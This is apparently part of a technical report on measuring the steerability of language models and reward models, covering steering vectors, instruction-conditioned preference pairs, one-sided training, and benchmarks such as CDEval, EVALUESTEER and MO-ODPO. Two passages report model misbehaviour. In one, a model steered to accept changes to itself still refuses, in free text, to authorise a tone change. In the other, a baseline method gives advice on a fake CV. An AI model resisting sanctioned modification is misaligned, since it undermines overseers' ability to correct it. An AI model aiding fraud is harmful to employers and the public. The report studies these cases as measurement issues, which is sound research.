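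Even for a single value, distances on a Plackett–Luce scale reflect how consistently judges tell texts apart, which can differ from how much the difference matters, as in the earlier spelling and medical examples. The judge also has to compare different kinds of text, because the anchors are mostly short descriptions of deeds or opinions, while the responses are answers of up to 100 words.

### The slope of a log-probability difference

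Research on *steering vectors* uses a measure between a ranking and a distance. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested such vectors on 40 datasets of two-choice questions in which one answer matches the behaviour. They computed each vector by averaging the difference in activations between the matching and non-matching answers.

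For each question, they measured the model's *propensity*:

m = log P(matching answer) − log P(other answer).

They calculated it from the model's raw token scores, which gives the same difference. They then added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the average propensity at each strength. The slope of that line is their measure of steerability. A slope of 2 means one extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer over the other by e², or about 7.4. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same slope to measure how far steering moves a model beyond its original preference.

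Unlike pairwise accuracy, the slope reflects the size of an effect. A vector that shifts the difference by 2 nats scores ten times as high as one that shifts it by 0.2, even if neither changes which answer is more likely. But the slope doesn't include a target, so a stronger response to steering always counts as better.

It also doesn't depend on the starting point. If one model's propensity is −6 + 2λ and another's is 2λ, where λ is the steering strength, both have a slope of 2. Yet at the highest strength tested, the first model still favours the wrong answer by about 20 to 1, while the second favours the right one by the same odds. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that, in general, shifting a nearly straight curve sideways leaves its slope unchanged.

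The absolute probabilities can matter even more. Suppose steering changes the probability of the matching answer from 30% to 2% and that of the other answer from 60% to 0.5%. The propensity rises from −0.69 to 1.39, which suggests clear success, even though the model now gives the matching answer far less often and 97.5% of the probability is on answers that the measure does not include. Comparing only the relative probabilities of two answers also hides likelihood displacement under DPO.

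Tan and colleagues found that in several datasets, steering moved almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. Some of the variation between questions depended on irrelevant features, such as whether the matching answer had the label A or B, although the team had balanced the labels. An average over questions can hide these failures. If half of the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average slope is 1, and the vector seems to work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) therefore also reports the share of questions on which steering lowers the propensity. This share is an ordinal measure, since it counts only the direction of each change, and it can reveal failures that the average misses.

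In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) deal with the missing probabilities by reporting the likelihoods of wanted and unwanted text separately. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on open-ended prompts with continuations written by GPT-4. One steering vector was meant to make the model *myopic*, or inclined to take smaller rewards now over larger ones later. Where the model's original preference was weakest, the unwanted continuations fell by 0.05 on their normalised log-likelihood scale, and the wanted continuations fell by 0.02. A measure based on the difference would show an improvement of 0.03, even though the wanted continuations had become less likely.

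Probabilities can also show how close a model came to giving a different output. Pres and colleagues asked the myopic model to continue a sentence about whether to take a new car now or wait a year for a better one. It wrote that it would wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the deciding word, it gave a probability of 0.39 to "latter", which meant waiting, and 0.39 to "immediate", so another random sample could easily have produced "immediate" instead. Steering error has the same weakness when it is measured from one response per request, as in Chang and colleagues' main test, where the model always chose the most likely next token. Averaging the error over several sampled responses would fix this.

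A vector that works on two fixed answers may not work in free text either. Pres and colleagues used another vector to make the model more willing to accept changes to itself, then asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. It chose "yes" when given "yes" and "no" as options, but when given no options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Their own measure reduces this problem by using open-ended prompts, but it still scores continuations written by GPT-4, which the steered model might never produce.

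## Preference pairs with and without the user's request

A preference pair can record that response A is better than response B, or that A is better for a particular user or instruction. Suppose the librarian wants a formal notice and her colleague from the children's reading group wants a chatty one. Shown a formal notice A and a casual notice B, the librarian picks A and her colleague picks B. If the dataset leaves out their requests, it contains the same pair twice with opposite labels. A reward model then minimises its average loss by giving A and B equal scores, with a loss of 0.693 each time. If the input includes the request, the model can score A higher for the librarian and B higher for her colleague, and both losses can approach zero.

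Most preference datasets include the prompt, which often contains an instruction. But InstructGPT's labellers, for example, ranked responses under the prompt the model had written them for, so the same two responses would not normally appear again with the opposite instruction. If 90% of the requests in such a dataset ask for more formal text, a reward model that always prefers formal text ranks 90% of those pairs correctly without using the instruction.

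### One pair under two instructions

A test can detect whether a model ignores the user's instruction by using each preference pair twice, under two opposite instructions. A model that ignores the instruction prefers the same response both times, so it gets exactly half the items right. If a pair counts as a success only when both answers are right, the same model scores zero. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score near zero indicates that the model is sticking to one response rather than guessing.

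Suppose a model's margin in favour of A is b + s when the user asks for formal text and b − s when the user asks for casual text. Here b is the model's own preference for A and s is the effect of the instruction. The model gets both answers right only if s is larger than the absolute value of b.

| Model | b | s | Margin, formal requested | Margin, casual requested | Items right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
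| Ignores the instruction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% | No |
| Responds too weakly | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 50% | No |
| Follows the instruction | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 100% | Yes |

For the model in the middle row, changing the instruction shifts the odds between A and B by a factor of e³, or about 20. It still gets the same scores as the model that ignores the instruction, because the test only checks whether the instruction overrides the model's own preference.

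Models' preferences are a fairly poor predictor of how well instructions work on them. In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could be steered towards one value when it conflicted with another, and found a weak negative correlation (−0.243) between the models' value preferences and their steerability.

### Training towards one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used the stricter version of this test to study what happens when training favours one side of a disagreement. Their questions came from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures:

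- acceptance of unequal authority;
- individualism or collectivism;
- tolerance of uncertainty;
- competition or care for others;
- long-term or short-term outlook;
- indulgence or restraint.

Each dimension has two opposite *poles*, and each answer expresses one of them. The team trained a separate copy of a model towards each pole of each dimension, for a total of twelve runs per method and setting. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce a given answer. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF. They used all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, only for evaluation.

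The team gave the models three tests throughout training. The *default* test asks a question without mentioning either pole and records how often the model picks the trained pole. The *steering* test describes one pole as a principle and tells the model to follow it without exception. The *recognition* test also describes a pole, but asks which answer fits it, regardless of which the model would choose. In the steering and recognition tests, a question counts as correct only if the model answers correctly for both poles.

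The multiple-choice steering test ranks two options by the probabilities that the model gives to their answer letters, A and B, averaged over both orders of the options. It measures policy ranking accuracy with an instruction in the prompt, and reversing the instruction reverses the correct ranking.

Llama-3.1 passed the steering test on 88% of questions before training and on 0.9% after three passes of SFT. By then it chose the trained pole by default on nearly every question. The results were almost the same for work and family, so the model had learned to favour the pole on topics it had not seen in training.

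The team also removed the options and asked the model to answer in its own words. GPT-5.6-Luna, a language model, rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the pole in question. The table shows Llama-3.1's ratings through SFT and the later repair.

| Stage | Steering test, multiple choice | Free text: follows a request for the opposite pole | Free text: default agreement with the trained pole |
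|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 6.28 | 4.00 |
| After 48 updates | 27% | 5.94 | 5.54 |
| After 1,314 updates | 0.7% | 4.89 | 6.11 |
| End of SFT | 0.9% | 5.12 | 6.09 |
| After recognition training | 95% | 6.63 (average for either pole) | 5.44 |

After 1,314 updates, the model almost never chose the opposite pole's answer when told to, but its own writing still leaned towards that pole on request. The multiple-choice figure therefore greatly exaggerates how much steerability users would lose in ordinary writing, where the free-text scores show a smaller loss.

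### How the loss depends on training pressure

Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker tie to the reference model. The figures below are converted to this report's β. After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the trained pole almost completely at every β from 0.05 to 2, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A model can therefore have a strong default and still be highly steerable, as in the last row of the first table, where the instruction outweighs the model's preference.

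With RLHF, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1 favoured the trained pole rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 92% at β = 0.001. These values of β are small partly because the reward models gave the two answers similar scores. For one reward model, the median gap was 0.42, which corresponds to a shift of 2.1 nats under the optimal policy at β = 0.2 and 420 nats at β = 0.001. Multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every β, and faster when β was smaller.

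In free text, longer RLHF training also reduced steerability, but weaker penalties did not make the decline worse. The final score was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001, the reverse of the order expected from the multiple-choice test.

The RLHF rankings are also less reliable because the models often gave little probability to either answer letter. At β = 0.1, the two letters together had an average probability of 13%, so the test compared two answers the model would rarely have given. The SFT result does not have this problem. In six of the twelve runs, the final model still put at least 80% of its probability on the letters, and steerability in those runs was at most 0.9%.

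To imitate disagreement, the team reversed the preferred answer on 25% of the questions used to train the reward model. At β = 0.001 this made little difference. The policy favoured the majority's pole on 93% of questions, compared with 92% for unanimous labels, which fits the amplification of majorities described earlier. With 45% of labels reversed, it favoured the majority's pole on 70% of questions. No instruction or user description explained the reversed labels, so they could only act as noise in the reward model's training.

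SFT uses no pairs, yet it caused the same loss of steerability as DPO and RLHF, so the cause seems to be the one-sided labels rather than the pairwise loss. Dierking and colleagues caution that their experiment is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training usually combines many objectives and values. They removed that variety to isolate the effect of training towards one side. They ran each configuration only once, so they could not estimate how much the results vary between runs.

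### Whether the model still recognises the other view

A model might fail the steering test because it can no longer identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can identify the answer but doesn't follow the request. Dierking and colleagues attribute most failures to a loss of recognition. During SFT, Llama-3.1's recognition score fell from 76% to 11%, and its steerability fell at roughly the same pace. Across the saved versions, the models rarely followed an instruction on questions where recognition had failed.

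However, a model could fail the recognition test even if it can still tell the answers apart, because it has learned to give its trained answer to any question in this format. The model could still argue for the opposite pole in free text, which suggests that it kept much of the knowledge.

Steering also doesn't seem to require success on the recognition test. Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so it was steerable on at least half of the questions where it failed the test. In a repeat of the experiment with political questions from Pew Research Center surveys, SFT reduced steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

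The repair was more successful than this explanation of the failure. Starting from the SFT models, the team trained only on recognition questions, covering both poles. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still favoured the originally trained pole by default on 90% of questions. This default was less stable in a few runs, falling to 35% in one. Seven of the twelve repaired models put less than 20% of their probability on the answer letters, but the other five put at least half there, and their steerability also averaged 95%.

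These recognition questions are paired items like those described at the start of this section. Each question appears with both principles, and the correct answer changes with the principle, so a model can't succeed by always picking the same answer. The repair might work for this reason even if the model had never lost the ability to recognise the other view. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may just be transfer between similar tasks.

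### Setting the mix of views

Recognition training restores a model's response to instructions but leaves its default one-sided. To control the default, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a target mix of views to the RLHF objective. If p is the share of the policy's responses that express each view, q is the developer's target and λ is the weight of the new penalty, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q).

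(The paper uses the inverse of λ as well as of β.) They prove that the best policy changes how often each view appears but keeps the same distribution of responses within each view as ordinary RLHF. The best mix is proportional to

p_RLHF^(1−a) · q^a, where a = λ/(λ + β).

In the earlier example, a 60% majority for the formal notice became odds of 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. Suppose the developer wants the policy to match the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1. The new odds are about 9.3 to 1 with λ = 0.1 (a = 0.5) and about 2.2 to 1 with λ = 0.9 (a = 0.9).

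*Stance-distribution matching* uses a language model to judge where each response falls between a dimension's two poles, then compares the mix over many questions with a target mix. The team tested it in two runs, each of which rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target mix for another. In the first, the trained model's preference for the rewarded pole rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target mix on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the preference rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

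This method addresses what a model writes when nobody has specified a view, so matching the target well does not show that the model is steerable. Suppose 60% of users want formal notices and 40% want casual ones, and the model writes them in those proportions regardless of who is asking. Only 52% of users would get the kind they wanted (0.6² + 0.4²). Dierking and colleagues leave open whether their method preserves steerability.

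### Choosing for a described user

A description of the user can also serve as the request. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models and language-model judges can choose the response that suits such a description. It combines 18 sets of values, taken from people's answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 user profiles. The styles vary in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

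For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote responses expressing opposite sides of a value, then rewrote them in different styles. Each question had four style variations and six kinds of comparison, so the benchmark contains 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairwise judgements. The correct response is the one that matches the user's values when the two responses differ in values, and the one that matches the user's preferred style when both take the same position.

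The team tested six models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and two trained reward models. Without a profile, accuracy was about 42%, a little below the 50% the team expected from a balanced design. With the full profile of around 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model reached about 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%.

The last figure is high partly by design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant facts. It shows that the remaining items have a recognisable answer, but not that models would do equally well on unfiltered ones. The drop to 75% is more informative, since the full profile contains the same relevant facts among many others. In Personalized RewardBench, a language model also did very well when given a short list of the user's criteria,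 so a short, relevant request may be much easier to follow than a long profile.

A model with 75% accuracy could also score as low as 50% under the stricter rule. If every pair appeared under two opposite profiles, the model could be right for both profiles on only half the pairs and give the same answer to both users on the other half.

When the user's values favoured one response, their style preferences favoured the other, and the prompt did not rank the two, the models chose the response in the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. This also happened when the profile contained equal numbers of value and style statements, so the length of the value section was not the cause. A librarian who asked for a warm notice taking a particular position might get a warm notice that takes the wrong position.

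Ghate and colleagues note that their benchmark tests selection between fixed responses, not open-ended writing. They add that the "misaligned" response is sometimes only more neutral than the other, so even the benchmark's correct answers do not show how well a response suits the user.

### Learning the request from examples

Users may find it easier to show what they want than to describe it. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model that takes example preference pairs as part of its input. To score a notice for the librarian, its input would include several pairs from her past choices. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the same model can score notices for her colleague if the input contains different examples.

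For each response, the model outputs a utility and a confidence. The difference between two utilities gives the probability that the user prefers one response, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The confidences determine how certain the model is about that probability. During training, a penalty pulls the model towards treating every probability as equally likely, but the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows.

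The penalty gives each pair a finite target margin, as IPO does. With the team's chosen setting, the loss is lowest at a probability of 11/12, or about 92% (a margin of 2.4), when there is one example, and at about 99.4% (a margin of 5.1) when there are sixteen.

To test whether the model follows examples that contradict common preferences, Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in two benchmarks of helpfulness and safety, for both the examples and the pairs being judged. The model followed the reversed preferences on up to 89% of pairs. A fixed reward model would average 50% accuracy over the original and reversed versions, because it gets each pair right in one version and wrong in the other.

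They also measured *calibrated steerability*, or whether the model changes its judgements in proportion to the examples. They reversed the preference in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of ten percentage points, and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. If 30% of the examples are reversed, the ideal model follows the reversed preference on 30% of the new pairs. The calibration error is the average absolute difference between these two percentages.

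The error was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64, lower than that of a language-model judge at every number of examples tested. A model that always kept to the original preference would have an error of 0.5, and one that followed the reversed preference half the time, whatever the examples, would have an error of 0.27. Eight examples can't be divided exactly into tenths, and rounding to whole examples would shift the actual shares by nearly 0.03 on average, which may explain some of the apparent benefit of more examples.

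In a separate comparison on a safety dataset with 32 examples, the full method had an error of 0.10. A model trained with the ordinary pairwise loss had an error of 0.26, even though its input also included the examples. In this case, therefore, the loss mattered as well as the addition of the request to the input.

Calibrated steerability is more like a distance than ordinary accuracy is, because it penalises a model for changing either more or less than a target share of its judgements. But it does not measure whether the model changed the right ones. A model that reversed a random 30% of its judgements would have no error if 30% of the examples were reversed.

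Users also don't always want the reward model to match the share. Suppose the librarian prefers formal notices but clicked the wrong one in 30% of her examples. The reward model should then favour formal notices every time, but a model that always favoured the majority choice would have a calibration error of 0.18. If the examples instead come from a group in which 30% want casual notices, matching the share makes more sense.

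The examples mainly helped the model adapt to unusual preferences. At predicting common preferences, it was only slightly better than a conventional reward model, even with many examples. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, while a conventional reward model scored 70.2% without any.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

These methods judge responses, but a policy can also learn from pairs whose labels depend on the request. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan et al., 2025) introduced MO-ODPO, which puts the desired weight of each objective in the prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. At each training step, the method picks weights at random and the policy writes two responses. Separate reward models score each response on each objective, and the response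 with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen one in an ordinary DPO update. The method is "online" because the pairs come from the policy as it trains.

Suppose the first response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 0.78 and 0.48, so the first response wins. With the weights swapped, the totals are 0.42 and 0.72, so the second wins. A policy that ignored the weights could not fit both labels.

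In this example, the first response wins whenever helpfulness has a weight above 0.5. Its advantage is only 0.1 at a weight of 0.6 and rises to 0.5 at a weight of 1, but DPO receives the same label in both cases. The policy can still learn gradual changes, because different pairs switch labels at different weights. A response that is better by 0.1 on helpfulness and worse by 0.4 on harmlessness wins only when the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.8. From this switching point, one can infer that the harmlessness difference is four times the helpfulness difference, which cannot be inferred from a single label.

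Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, using conversations scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries scored for quality and factual consistency. When they plotted the policy's average rewards at eleven weightings of the two objectives, the points were spread evenly along the curve, which they take as evidence of steerability. MO-ODPO's curve was better than those of all the alternatives except one method, which trains a separate policy for each objective and blends the policies' parameters. That method scored higher on each objective alone, but MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs between the two.

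Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared the responses at two opposite weightings, 0.8 to 0.2 and the reverse. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than those of the other methods. A policy won only if its response was better on one quality and at least tied on the other, so the win rate measures overall response quality more than responsiveness to the weights.

In one example, a user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. MO-ODPO's response warned against it and listed the risks when the weight on helpfulness was 0.8, and declined to help when the weight was 0.2. A competing method, trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt, gave advice on a fake CV at 0.8 and declined at 0.2. The competing method's responses changed more with the weights, but MO-ODPO's response was safer. Without a target for each weighting, we cannot tell which method came closer to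 the request.

The results also depended on which weights the policy saw in training. On the conversations, training mostly with extreme weights taught the policy to be either helpful or harmless, with little in between. On the summaries, training mostly with balanced weights made its responses cluster around a single compromise. Including the request in each pair is therefore not enough if the requests are poorly spread. Choosing a suitable spread avoided both problems, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning on weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

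One of the baselines in the MO-ODPO paper puts the desired reward values in the prompt instead of weights. An evaluator could then measure the distance between the requested and the achieved reward, but the paper compares only the curves.

### Pairs that can reveal side effects

Even when a pair includes the request, its label does not record how far the better response is from the target. The label also usually omits side effects, such as formal notice A being harder to read.

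A pair can reveal this kind of side effect if both responses make the requested change equally well. Suppose two rewrites are equally formal, but one is as easy to read as the original and the other is harder. The easier one is correct if the request is "more formal, but no harder to read", and the harder one is correct if it is "more formal and harder to read". A model that treats formality and difficulty as the same thing would fail at least one of these items.

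EVALUESTEER partly does this with the comparisons in which both responses take the same position and differ only in style. CDEval doesn't, because its two answers differ along the dimension in the instruction, and the free-text judge rates only that dimension. There are signs that one value can affect another, though. In the second test of stance-distribution matching, many of the questions about individualism also involved indulgence, which the reward favoured. Dierking and colleagues give this overlap as a reason for the smaller improvement.

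Covering every combination of attributes this way would take many pairs. A user might want to raise, lower or leave alone each of the four text attributes from the steerability probe, which gives 80 possible directions of change. Even then, a matched pair tests only whether a model prefers the response without the side effect, not whether the model's own writing avoids it.
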